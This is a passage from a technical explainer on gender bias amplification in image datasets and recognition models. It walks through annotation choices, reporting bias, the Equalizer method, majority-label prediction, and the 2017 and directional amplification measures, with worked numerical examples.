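To keep the right proportions, the annotator would have to label a random two thirds of the women and a random fifth of the men as nurses. This would preserve the odds ratio of 8, on average, but only 59% of the labels would be right. With no other evidence, the annotator has to choose between getting more labels right and preserving the association between gender and occupation.

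Asking several people doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that 80% of helmeted riders are men and that each of five caption writers guesses in that proportion, independently of the others. A majority vote will record 94% of the riders as men. The caption rule for COCO, which drops a picture if the writers disagree, does even worse:

$$\frac{0.8^5}{0.8^5 + 0.2^5} \approx 0.999$$

If the writers use a neutral word such as "person" 60% of the time, the rule still records about 90% of the labelled riders as men. The effect on the whole dataset would be smaller because many riders' gender is visible.

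Guessed gender labels cause problems in training even when their proportions are right. If a rider whose gender is not visible is labeled "man", the model can only associate the word with the helmet, the motorcycle and the road, so it learns to infer gender from the setting. Bhargava argues that a model also needs examples of people without visible gender cues, captioned with neutral words. Otherwise it has little chance to learn when a neutral word is appropriate.

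### Allowing "unknown" as a label

The most obvious remedy is to let annotators say that they can't tell. The MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People) annotations for Open Images do this for gender. The process they replaced made it easy to miss people, because annotators of the original training data drew boxes around people using the most specific labels already confirmed for the picture. If these were "person" and "woman", they boxed the women and could leave out men and anyone whose gender was unclear.

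For *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, annotators went through 100,000 of the images again and drew a box around every person. They then recorded each person's perceived gender, with "unknown" as an option. Their guidelines included example pictures that went against stereotypes and a note that no single feature, such as jewellery or short hair, determines gender expression. Annotators were to choose "unknown" if the picture didn't contain enough information, but could still pick a gender for someone whose face was hidden.

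The number of boxes rose from 357,870 to 454,331, and about 30% of the images gained at least one. "Unknown" was the most common gender label, with 179,612 people, or 40%, well above the 26.6% in the COCO study, perhaps because the COCO researchers excluded small figures. Among people labeled with a gender, the masculine share fell only slightly, from 65% to 63%. The new labels describe individual people more faithfully, but most of the overall skew remains.

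An "unknown" option can introduce its own skew. If annotators mark women with short hair as unknown more often than women with long hair, the women who remain in the count will look more stereotypical than women in general. A developer can sensibly leave the unknown cases out of a gender count, but leaving them out of the training data would remove the pictures from which a model could learn to use "person".

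MIAP has no equivalent for occupations. A dataset could offer the label "healthcare worker" for the woman in scrubs, but imSitu's instruction to use the most specific noun encourages annotators to choose "nurse" or "doctor" instead.

### Reporting bias

Captions can misrepresent a group of pictures even if every word in them is true. People tend to mention what they find unusual and leave out what they take for granted, which researchers call reporting bias. A caption writer may specify "male nurse" or "female surgeon" but write just "nurse" for a woman or "surgeon" for a man.

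Van Miltenburg measured a similar habit for ethnicity. In pictures with "baby" in a description, a search found ethnic labels for 5 of 504 white babies, 3 of 66 Asian babies and 4 of 36 Black babies. The numbers are small, but anyone who counted only the labels would think that Asian and Black babies together outnumbered white ones.

The effect on occupations is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a dataset has pictures of 90 female and 10 male nurses. Writers specify the gender for 6 of the men and 5 of the women:

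| | Women | Men | Share who are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Caption specifies gender | 5 | 6 | 45% |
| Caption says only "nurse" | 85 | 4 | 96% |

Most of the nurse captions that mention gender refer to men. But the pictures whose captions say only "nurse" skew more strongly towards women than the full set does. This could matter for an image generator, because a user who asks for "a nurse" is using wording that mostly appears with pictures of women. Someone who checked only the captions for bias would miss this and might even conclude that the dataset leans towards male nurses.

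Gender can also affect whether annotators mention a person's role. In *Run Like a Girl!*, Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023) studied ManyNames, a dataset in which about 36 people each gave a one-term name to the same object or person in a picture. They selected pictures of 527 women and girls and 1,219 men and boys playing sports. On average, 46% of the names for male players referred to the sport, as "surfer" does, compared with 35% for female players. The rest were words like "man" and "woman". A model trained on the names reproduced this difference and showed no sign of increasing it, although the test had only 89 pictures.

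Harrison and colleagues interpret this as a failure to see sportswomen as athletes. Reporting bias could also explain it, since people may think a surfer's gender is more worth mentioning if she is a woman. Either way, the result supports the earlier concern that imSitu's gender counts may miss more men than women.

### Training a model to look at the person

Burns and colleagues tried to correct the problem in the model instead of the data. They worked with a captioning model that writes one word at a time, based on the picture and the words already written. Such a model can write "man" because it detects a snowboard, regardless of who is riding it. Their version, Equalizer, is meant to choose a gendered word only when the person's appearance supports it.

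The method uses COCO's hand-drawn outlines of people. During training, the researchers paint over the people in a copy of each picture, leaving the surroundings visible. At the point where the human caption has "man" or "woman", a penalty pushes the model to give the two words equal probability. On the original picture, a second penalty pushes it towards the word in the caption. For a picture captioned "woman", the quantity to minimise is roughly:

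$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + 10\,\lvert p_{\text{hidden}}(\text{woman}) - p_{\text{hidden}}(\text{man}) \rvert + \frac{p_{\text{visible}}(\text{man})}{p_{\text{visible}}(\text{woman})}$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for departing from the human caption. The last term is a ratio, so it doesn't force the model to use a gendered word. If the probabilities are 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the ratio of "man" to "woman" is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 if the probabilities of "woman" and "man" are both halved and that of "person" rises to 0.65.

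Equalizer named the wrong gender in 7.0% of test pictures, compared with 12.8% for the same captioning model without the new penalties. On a test set with 500 pictures of each gender, the error fell from 19.3% to 8.1%. Nearly all of the improvement was for women:

| Pictures of | Model | Right gender | Wrong gender | No gender given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Standard | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| Women | Equalizer | 57% | 13% | 30% |
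| Men | Standard | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Men | Equalizer | 59% | 5% | 36% |

Equalizer used neutral words more often for both women and men, and it correctly identified men less often than before. Some of this drop may not be a loss, because the test labels come from captions, and some pictures labeled "man" may not show the person's gender. "Person" is the better answer for those pictures. The scores don't separate them from pictures where the model used a neutral word even though the gender was visible.

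Two other tests show that the surroundings still influenced Equalizer's captions. With the people painted over, the captions mentioned men about twice as often as women, though they should have mentioned both equally often. The researchers also covered small regions of the pictures one at a time to find which mattered most for the word "man". That region was on the person in 51% of cases, compared with 40% for the standard model, so it was still elsewhere in nearly half.

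Bhargava objected that Equalizer's penalties encourage the model to use the part of the picture showing the person but don't guarantee that it will, and that the gendered word still influences the rest of the caption. After generating "man", for example, a model may add a suit and tie. Bhargava instead trained a captioning model on text with the gendered words replaced by neutral ones, and used a separate classifier to supply the gender. The classifier was given only the part of the picture containing the person, so it couldn't use the background, though it could still use clothes. The combined system did better than a standard captioning model on pictures that went against the stereotypes in COCO.

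In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) hid the gendered words in captions and trained a text classifier to guess the person's gender from the remaining words, first for human captions and then for a model's. If the classifier does better on the model's captions, the model describes women and men more differently than people do. By this measure, Equalizer made gender bias worse, although it was designed to reduce it. It got "man" and "woman" right more often, but stereotypes still affected the other words in its captions. Later work such as *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024) therefore scores captioning models on both wrong gender words and the gender information in the rest of the caption.

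## Why a model may give every ambiguous case the majority label

A model can exaggerate a skew even if it has learned nothing false about its training data. In a toy example by Taori and Hashimoto, two thirds of the female healthcare workers are labeled "nurse" and one third "doctor", with no visible difference between the two groups. A model can learn at most that a new picture of such a worker has a two-thirds probability of showing a nurse. The labels it outputs then depend on how the system turns that probability into an answer.

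Under majority-label prediction, every picture gets the label "nurse", which is right for two thirds of them, or 66.7%. Under sampling prediction, the system answers "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, whoever is in the picture. It is right when a nurse happens to get "nurse" or a doctor happens to get "doctor", so its accuracy is:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 55.6\%$$

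For 300 such pictures, the expected results are:

| | Nurses labelled correctly | Doctors labelled correctly | Accuracy | Share labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 200 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 66.7% | 100% |
| Sampling | 133 of 200 | 33 of 100 | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Sampling keeps the ratio of nurses to doctors but still mislabels two thirds of the doctors and a third of the nurses. These errors matter less when counting the doctors in a collection than when tagging one person's photo.

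If *p* is the share of the more common label, sampling labels in proportion to their frequency lowers accuracy by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) compared with always predicting the majority label. This loss is never more than 12.5 percentage points. Always predicting the majority label overstates its share by 1 − *p*, so the distortion is largest when the two labels are almost equally common. If 51% of the people in ambiguous cases are nurses, labelling everyone a nurse gains about one point of accuracy over sampling and overstates the share of nurses by 49 points.

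### When other cues are visible

In the earlier example of 400 pictures, the best rule based on gender alone is to call every woman a nurse and every man a doctor, which is right for 70% of the pictures. If gender weren't visible either, the best rule would be to call everyone a nurse, which would be right for 55%. Using gender therefore adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, so a developer who selects models by accuracy will prefer one that uses it.

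Further cues can reverse the direction of the error. Suppose that 80% of the 100 female doctors and 30% of the 200 female nurses have a visible stethoscope:

| | Nurses | Doctors | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a stethoscope | 60 | 80 | Doctor |
| Women without one | 140 | 20 | Nurse |

The most accurate classifier now labels 140 of the 300 women as doctors, although only 100 are. It labels 220 correctly (73%), but its errors favour the less common occupation, because it labels 60 nurses as doctors and only 20 doctors as nurses. The classifier gives each picture the most common label among pictures that look like it, which need not be the most common label overall.

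This happens only if female doctors have a visible stethoscope more than twice as often as female nurses do, because nurses outnumber doctors two to one among the women. If only half of the female doctors had one, the 60 nurses with stethoscopes would outnumber the 50 doctors, and the best classifier would again label every woman a nurse.

Gender still affects the labels in the stethoscope example. If the same percentages apply to the 80 male doctors and 20 male nurses, doctors outnumber nurses by 16 to 14 even among the men without a stethoscope, so the classifier labels every man a doctor. It labels women without a stethoscope as nurses. Women make up 58% of the people labelled as doctors, close to the true 56%, so the bias score for "doctor" would show little bias. But the odds ratio between gender and predicted occupation is infinite, because all 20 male nurses are labelled as doctors.

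### The argument and its premises

The argument that a model will give every ambiguous picture the majority label has four premises:

1. Nothing visible separates the nurses from the doctors.
2. One label is more common than the other among these pictures in the training data.
3. The system must output exactly one label for each picture.
4. The goal is to be right as often as possible.

The majority label is the most accurate guess for ambiguous cases if new pictures have the same mix as the training data. If the mix differs, another label may be more accurate. In a hospital with two female doctors for every female nurse, a program that tags every woman as a nurse would be right only a third of the time.

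The premise of ambiguity is rarely true in full, since most pictures contain some evidence. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what happens when the evidence is merely weak. They assume that the features of each class follow bell curves with the same spread. *D* measures how far apart the centres of the two classes are, in standard deviations. If *p* is the true share of the majority label, the most accurate classifier predicts that label for this share of cases:

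$$1 - (1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta + \tfrac{D}{2}\right) - p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta - \tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta = -\tfrac{1}{D}\ln\tfrac{p}{1-p}$$

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For two thirds nurses, the formula gives:

| Distance *D* | Share labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 67% |

The exaggeration shrinks as the evidence improves. It always favours the majority under these assumptions, but the stethoscope example doesn't meet them because a stethoscope is either there or not. Leino and colleagues call this part of the bias unavoidable, since any correction makes the predictions less accurate. They found a similar pattern in real data. A simple classifier overpredicted the majority by 12 percentage points on a dataset about drug use with a *D* of 0.86 and a 78% majority, and by 2 points on breast cancer data with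 a *D* of 1.81 and a 63% majority.

Whether a model must choose a single label depends on how the product is designed. A photo-tagging program could instead show its probabilities, leave the tag blank or use the broader tag "healthcare worker". Each of these avoids a false tag, but a user who searches for photos of doctors will find fewer of them.

The premise about accuracy is not quite true of training. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. If a model gives "nurse" the same probability *q* for all the lookalike pictures, the average is:

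$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln(1-q)$$

The average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.64, when *q*, the probability the model gives to "nurse", is exactly two thirds. If *q* were 99%, the loss would be 1.54. So in principle, training leads to the right probabilities, and the exaggeration appears only when the system reports the most likely label and discards the rest.

A developer could penalize labeling a doctor as a nurse more heavily than the reverse. But if the penalty is more than twice as large, the best rule is to label all the women in the original thought experiment as doctors, so they still all get the same label. Splitting them between the two labels makes sense only if the goal concerns the whole set, such as matching the ratio of nurses to doctors.

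### Classifiers that behave like samplers

Taori and Hashimoto use the term "consistently calibrated" for training methods that preserve such ratios. Let φ be a number that records the bias of interest for a picture and its label, such as 1 for a woman labelled "nurse" and 0 otherwise. A method is consistently calibrated with error δ if the average of φ under the model's labels *f*(*x*) stays within δ of its average under the training labels *y*:

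$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(x, f(x))]\,\right| \le \delta$$

The averages are also taken over repeated draws of the training set, and the condition must hold for any distribution of labels over the same kinds of pictures. In the thought experiment, the gap is 33 points if the model always predicts the majority label and zero if it samples labels. Taori and Hashimoto need this condition to limit how far bias can grow under repeated retraining.

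A model is calibrated in the usual sense if, for example, about 67% of the pictures to which it gives a 67% probability of "nurse" do show nurses. The ideal model in the thought experiment meets that standard but still labels every woman a nurse if it reports only the most probable label.

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, found that many classifiers don't distort the ratio in this way, even though they report only their top label. In one experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles, and labeled each picture either "animal" or "object". They then changed the label of a random 30% of the cats to "object" and trained a network until it reproduced every training label, including the false ones.

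The most accurate answer for a new cat would be "animal", but the network labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects, while its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. In a similar experiment with the original ten classes, Nakkiran and Bansal varied the share of false labels in one class from zero to 100%. The most accurate classifier would switch abruptly from the true label to the false one at 50%, but the network's share of false labels rose roughly in line with the share in the training data.

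The network gives the same picture the same answer every time, so it isn't choosing at random. It may be doing something like a nearest-neighbour classifier, a simpler method that copies the label of the most similar training picture. If a third of the lookalike women in the training data are labelled "doctor", about a third of new ones will be closest to one of those and get the same label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers preserve the share of each label under mild conditions. They conjecture that neural networks do something similar, and experiments support this.

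According to the conjecture, the share of pictures that a network gives each label should match the true share within any group of pictures that the network could learn to recognise. AlexNet, an early image classifier, correctly labelled only 56.5% of the pictures in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. But it nearly always recognised dogs as dogs, and it labelled 20.9% of them as terriers, close to the true 22.4%. By analogy, a network that could recognise women in scrubs might label the right share of them as doctors but often choose the wrong women.

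The result depends on the model fitting its training labels exactly. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows that such a model has to store all the label noise, the part of the labels that the pictures can't predict. For a random two-to-one split, that comes to 0.92 bits per picture. Developers often prevent an exact fit by stopping training early or penalising large weights. In Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, models trained in these ways reproduced less of the noise, and stronger penalties brought one type of model closer to the most accurate classifier.

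Combining several models has a similar effect. If each model independently labels an ambiguous picture "nurse" with probability two thirds, a majority vote of five models gives "nurse" 79% of the time, and a vote of 25 models gives "nurse" 96% of the time. Some standard ways to improve accuracy can therefore turn a classifier that behaves like a sampler into one that gives nearly every ambiguous picture the majority label.

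The imSitu model doesn't behave like a sampler. Taori and Hashimoto trained it on the dataset and looked at activities for which 60% to 80% of the gendered labels are female. The labels for these activities were 70% female in the data and 90% female in the model's predictions.

### Amplification in the probabilities

*Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) examined how much of the amplification on imSitu comes from forcing the model to choose one label. Suppose the model gives a picture a probability of 0.6 for "woman cooking" and 0.4 for "man cooking". A count of top predictions records one woman. The researchers also added up the probabilities, so that the picture counts as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. If the forced choice were the only cause of amplification, the summed probabilities should match the training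 data, apart from chance differences.

It was closer to the training data but did not match:

| | Top predictions | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Activities more than 5 points from their training share | 173 | 109 |
| Average amplification | 9.7 points | 3.2 points |

The averages are better evidence than the counts of activities. Each activity has few test pictures, so some will miss the 5-point margin by chance, while chance errors in opposite directions largely cancel in an average.

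Jia and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities to bring the gender shares back in line with the training data. Average amplification in the probabilities fell from 3.2 points to −0.5, with almost no loss of accuracy, but amplification in the top predictions only fell from 9.7 points to 6.7. Both comparisons suggest that about a third of the amplification was already in the probabilities and that forcing the model to pick one label added the rest. The thought experiment seems to describe most of the amplification on imSitu.

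Jia and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the model's probabilities became more extreme as it overfitted the training data, but they did not test this explanation. Overfitting could explain the result if it made the model give "woman" too high a probability for most ambiguous pictures of cooking. But overconfidence doesn't have to shift the total, since a model can overestimate the probability of "woman" for some pictures and of "man" for others.

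### Theories of how training adds bias

Leino and colleagues describe one way training can skew a model even when both labels are equally common. Suppose a stethoscope is strong evidence for "doctor", while dozens of details, such as the colour of the scrubs or the lighting, are each very weak evidence for "nurse". With too few training pictures, gradient descent, the usual training method, gives the weak cues too much weight. Each error is small, but they add up because they all favour "nurse".

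In a test on artificial data, two classes were equally common and each had one strong cue, but 1,000 weak cues all pointed to the same class. The model overpredicted that class by 24 percentage points. In related tests, the bias shrank as the training set grew.

This kind of bias can be removed without loss of accuracy, unlike the bias that comes from ambiguity. Leino and colleagues trained a network on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive". About half of the faces were labelled attractive, but the network overpredicted one of the two labels by 7.7 points. When they removed weak features from the network's last layer, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%.

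That network's original predictions don't fit well with Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture, under which the overall shares should have matched. Nakkiran and Bansal also used CelebA, with a different network, and found that the shares did match. The two results may be compatible, because Leino and colleagues trained their network until it stopped improving, which doesn't guarantee that it fitted every training label.

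A model may use gender as a shortcut because it is often easier to see than an occupation. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues found amplification mainly when a model could recognise the group more easily than the class it had to predict (*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, 2022). But such shortcuts are only part of the explanation. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites work in which models treated groups unequally merely because one group varied more than the other or lay further from the overall average.

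*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on the order in which a model learns. Each training step follows the combined pull of all the training examples, so a large majority mostly determines its direction. In this theory, a model can first approach the state it would have reached without the minority, then correct itself only slowly because the remaining pull is weak.

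The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes, by removing pictures from one class. With only 50 left, a standard network got almost none of them right for about 60 passes through the data. The researchers also measured how much longer the rare class took to reach 90% accuracy than the dataset as a whole. This delay was 292% of the original training time with 50 pictures, 113% with 1,500, and zero with 4,000. A two-to-one split between nurses and doctors would be like keeping 2,500 pictures, which is between the last two cases, so the delay could be modest. Larger networks generally had shorter delays.

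This theory concerns differences that a model can eventually learn. If a badge distinguishes the doctors, a model that has trained too briefly may still treat the pictures as ambiguous, and longer training could correct that. More training would not help with pictures that really are indistinguishable, except by making the model memorise their labels.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analyse a version of ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights) that imitates a simple neural network. In the cases they examined, longer training increased amplification when the model had more parameters than training examples, and mostly reduced it when the model had fewer. Amplification could occur even when the two groups were the same size.

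The advice to train for longer and the warning against it are easier to reconcile because the two studies measured different things. Bachoc and colleagues measured how long a model takes to learn a rare group. Subramonian and colleagues compared the gap in error between two groups under a shared model with the gap when each group has its own model. They call it amplification when the shared model has the larger gap.

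By that standard, the 400-picture example would show no amplification if gender were the only cue. A shared model would label every woman a nurse and every man a doctor, with error rates of 33% for women and 20% for men. Separate models for women and men would do the same, so the gap would be 13 points either way, even though every female doctor and male nurse would be mislabeled.

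## Bias amplification in recognition models: definition and measurements

Bias amplification is a stronger association between gender and a label in a model's output than in its training data. It is difficult to measure because the best-known measure can indicate a weaker association when the association has become total.

### The 2017 measure

Zhao and colleagues start from the bias score, the share of an activity's gendered pictures that show one particular gender. They calculate it once from the training labels (*b*\*) and once from the labels a model gives to new pictures ($\tilde b$). Each activity is paired with the gender it leans towards in training, and the measure is the average change for these pairs:

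$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\;b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

*O* is the set of activities or objects and *G* the set of genders, so 1/|*G*| is one half here. The calculation doesn't require correct labels for the new pictures, but it assumes they have the same mix as the training pictures.

The imSitu model moved some activities a long way:

| Activity | Men in the training data | Men in the model's output |
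|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40% | 12% |
| Tuning | 88% | 100% |

Women's share of the cooks rose from 67% in the training data to 84% in the model's predictions. The "68%" in the paper's abstract is the difference between women's share (84%) and men's (16%), and its 33% for the training data is calculated the same way.

The average amplification on imSitu was 0.050, or 5 percentage points, and 0.072 for activities with a training score above 0.7. On COCO it was 0.036, and 0.081 for the strongly skewed objects. (A table in the same paper gives slightly different COCO averages, 0.032 on the development pictures and 0.040 on the test pictures.)

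The 28-point shift for serving is unusually large. Only 46% of the imSitu activities showed any amplification, so the average must come from large shifts in a minority of them. The figures for single activities are rough because the development set has only about 50 pictures per activity.

### A case where the measure fails

The invented set of 400 pictures has 200 female and 20 male nurses, and 100 female and 80 male doctors. Suppose a model always recognises gender correctly but labels every woman a nurse and every man a doctor. Gender then determines the predicted occupation, so a measure of amplification should give a clearly positive score.

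Women are the majority in both occupations, so the 2017 measure tracks the share of women in each:

| Occupation | Women in the data | Women in the output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 200 of 220 (0.909) | 300 of 300 (1) | +0.091 |
| Doctor | 100 of 180 (0.556) | 0 of 100 (0) | −0.556 |

The average is −0.23, which would mean the model had reduced the bias. This is wrong because the measure compares each share with one half instead of with women's 75% share of the whole set. It therefore treats doctor as a female-leaning occupation and counts the women's disappearance as an improvement.

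This flaw also affects real data, as Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification*. Zhao and colleagues' COCO data have about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the gendered pictures with an oven, which is well below their share of the whole collection, yet the 2017 measure counts ovens as leaning male. The model exaggerated the stereotype that links ovens with women. Men's share of the pictures it labelled with an oven was 10 points lower than in the training data, but the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

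### Two directions of amplification

The 2017 measure also can't distinguish errors in occupation from errors in gender. A second model might recognise every occupation correctly but guess gender from it, labelling all 220 nurses as women and all 180 doctors as men. Its output also has no male nurses or female doctors, so its score is again −0.23. Both models are wrong about the same 120 people, the female doctors and male nurses, but the first gets their occupation wrong and the second gets their gender wrong.

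Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure separates these errors. For each gender *a* and label *t*, it first checks whether the pair occurs more often in the training data than it would if gender and label were unrelated:

$$y_{at} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(a,t) > P(a)\,P(t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It then averages the changes over all pairs, reversing the sign for pairs that are rarer than expected:

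$$\frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t}\left[\,y_{at}\,\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\,\Delta_{at}\right]$$

The change Δ has two versions, in which a hat marks the model's output:

$$\text{gender to label:}\quad \Delta_{at} = P(\hat t \mid a) - P(t \mid a)$$

$$\text{label to gender:}\quad \Delta_{at} = P(\hat a \mid t) - P(a \mid t)$$

The first version asks how often the model predicts "nurse" for people who really are labelled as women. The second asks how often it predicts "woman" for people who really are labelled as nurses. For the model that guesses occupation from gender, the first version works out as follows:

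| Pair | Share of pictures if unrelated | Actual share | Change in the label's share within the gender | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | 41% | 50% | 67% to 100% | +0.33 |
| Woman, doctor | 34% | 25% | 33% to 0% | +0.33 |
| Man, nurse | 14% | 5% | 20% to 0% | +0.20 |
| Man, doctor | 11% | 20% | 80% to 100% | +0.20 |

The average is +0.27. The same calculation in the other direction gives +0.32 for the model that guesses gender from occupation:

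| Model | 2017 measure | Gender to label | Label to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses occupation from gender | −0.23 | +0.27 | 0 |
| Guesses gender from occupation | −0.23 | 0 | +0.32 |

A photo-tagging program makes the first kind of error when it labels a female surgeon "nurse", and a captioning program makes the second when it writes "man" for a surgeon in a mask. Wang and Russakovsky point out that few applications need to predict gender, and that a developer can remove the second kind of error by not predicting it.

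A negative score doesn't mean the model is good. A model that labels all 400 people as nurses scores −0.23 from gender to label because gender doesn't affect its answer, but it mislabels every doctor.

### What the directional measure found in COCO

Zhao and colleagues reported that a model strengthened the association between keyboards and men. Men's share of the keyboard pictures with a gender label was 70% in the training data and 83% in the model's output. Wang and Russakovsky measured the effect of gender on keyboard predictions separately from the effect of keyboards on gender predictions, and found that the amplification came from the gender predictions. The model predicted "man" for 78% of the keyboard pictures, when 70% showed men. It did not overpredict keyboards in pictures of men, since it predicted one in 0.20% of them, when 0.32% had one.

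Much of the average amplification on COCO arises because the model predicted "man" too often overall, for 75.6% of the pictures when men appeared in 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky raised the probability required for the model to predict "man" so that its overall rate was correct, the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the objects lean male by that measure, so a general excess of "man" predictions registers as amplification for nearly all of them. This can't be the whole explanation for imSitu, where predictions for cooking and serving moved towards women while those for tuning moved towards men.

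In another experiment, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network to predict both objects and gender in COCO pictures, and repeated the training with the people covered by visual noise or blocked out completely. These are the averages over five runs:

| People in the pictures | 2017 measure | Gender to object | Object to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Covered by noise | 0.014 | −0.004 | 0.043 |
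| Blocked out | 0.019 | −0.005 | 0.049 |

When the people in the images are hidden, the network has to guess gender from the objects around them, and bias amplification from objects to gender nearly doubles. Amplification from gender to objects falls, because gender can no longer influence the object predictions as much. The 2017 measure does not separate the two directions and shows only an increase.

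The 0.001 is within the margin of error of zero, but it does not show that seeing a person's gender has almost no effect on which objects the network predicts, because the last two columns are not on comparable scales. Most objects appear in a small share of the pictures, so even a large relative change produces a small Δ. For example, keyboards drop from 0.32% to 0.20% of the pictures of men, a decrease of more than a third, which contributes a Δ of only −0.0012.

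### What a score of zero means

A model that makes no mistakes has no bias amplification in either direction, however skewed its data are. Wang and Russakovsky see this as an advantage for tasks with a known right answer, because reducing amplification doesn't conflict with accuracy. It is a weakness when the data reflect unfair treatment. In their example, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend showed almost no amplification between two racial groups, but it wrongly classified people as high risk much more often in one group than in the other.

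When a task has no right answer, the amplification score depends on the reference point. Wang and Russakovsky tested a fill-in-the-blank language model on sentences about occupations with "he" or "she" missing. The same answers gave an occupation-to-pronoun amplification of 0.14 relative to equal use of the two pronouns, 0.04 relative to English Wikipedia (part of the model's training data), and −0.13 relative to the US workforce.

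### Experiments with artificial groups

Hall and colleagues replaced gender with an artificial group so that they could control the skew exactly. They used pictures of clothes from Fashion MNIST and of animals, plants and objects from CIFAR-100. In each dataset, they randomly divided the original categories into two classes, and a network had to predict the class. They then inverted some of the pictures, much like photographic negatives, and used inverted and normal pictures as the two groups.

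Inversion is unrelated to what a picture shows, so the researchers could choose how strongly to link it to class. In one setting they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. They used the directional measure from group to class, with inversion as the group, to test whether inversion influenced the predicted class more than the data warranted.

In the pictures of clothes, amplification was zero when the two classes had equal shares of inverted pictures. It grew with the skew until near the maximum, then fell to zero when inversion completely determined the class, because the association could not get any stronger. On CIFAR-100, amplification peaked at a smaller skew and became negative at the maximum. The researchers suspect that the network sometimes failed to detect the inversion. A network trained specifically to detect it was right for 96% of the CIFAR-100 pictures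 and 100% of the pictures of clothes.

Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers from 8 to 110, the width of the layers and the penalty on large weights, and found that amplification was lowest somewhere in the middle of the range. They think a weak network relies on inversion because it is easy to detect, whereas a very powerful one can use inversion on top of the real evidence to make its predictions more confident. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer may have to accept either slightly lower accuracy or slightly more amplification.

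Amplification generally fell as training data increased, but it was also low with very little data, perhaps because the network memorised accidental details and never learned the link between inversion and class. If two datasets differ in size, either one could therefore produce more amplification.

Amplification was strongest early in training and then fell, though it rose slightly each time the learning rate dropped. The network quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the skew, but it was very inaccurate on the rest at first and improved on them much more slowly. This agrees with the theory of Bachoc and colleagues that a model first learns the majority pattern and corrects itself later.

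Hall and colleagues suspected that the early peak occurred because inversion was easier to recognise than the class. To check, they swapped the roles, so that the network predicted whether a picture was inverted and its content served as the group. The network then weakened the association early in training instead of amplifying it.

A second test varied the difficulty more gradually. Each picture blended two images, one showing the class (such as an aeroplane) and the other showing the group (such as a bird). When the class image dominated, the network's predictions were less skewed than the data. As the group image became more prominent, the skew in the predictions grew and eventually exceeded the skew in the data.

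### From inverted pictures to people

These experiments show that a statistical link between a group and a class is enough to cause amplification if the group is easy to recognise, even without prejudiced annotators or any real connection between the two. Both conditions seem to hold for the woman in scrubs.

However, every inverted picture still showed its class, so a network could learn to ignore the inversion. With truly ambiguous images, a network has no clear sign of the class to rely on instead, so amplification may not decline during training as it did here.

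Inversion also changes one thing in a picture and nothing else. A researcher can't switch a person's gender this way in a real photograph, because pictures of women and men can differ in clothing, pose, setting and the photographer's choices. Some of these differences are also evidence of occupation.

The experiments by Hall and colleagues identify conditions that make amplification more likely, but they can't predict its size in a dataset of people. They tested only two classes and two groups at a time. Hall and colleagues recommend that developers consider amplification when choosing a network's size, penalties and training time. For pictures of people, that requires gender labels. Finding out how easily a model recognises gender may also require building a gender classifier, which a developer may have good reason to avoid.

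### Measuring amplification on balanced data

Both measures are zero whatever the model predicts when every activity has equal numbers of women and men. No pair is then more common than expected, so *y* is zero throughout the directional formula. The changes cancel out because a model that predicts "woman" more often for an activity predicts "man" less often.

Hall and colleagues found zero bias amplification when the data had no skew, but this result follows partly from how they define their measure. It doesn't show that a model trained on balanced data treats the groups alike.

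Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, use hairnets as an example of the problem. Suppose half the people in a dataset's cooking pictures are women, but it is mostly the women who wear hairnets, and the hairnets are unlabelled. A model could learn to associate hairnets with women and use them to guess gender. The counts of women and men would not reveal this.

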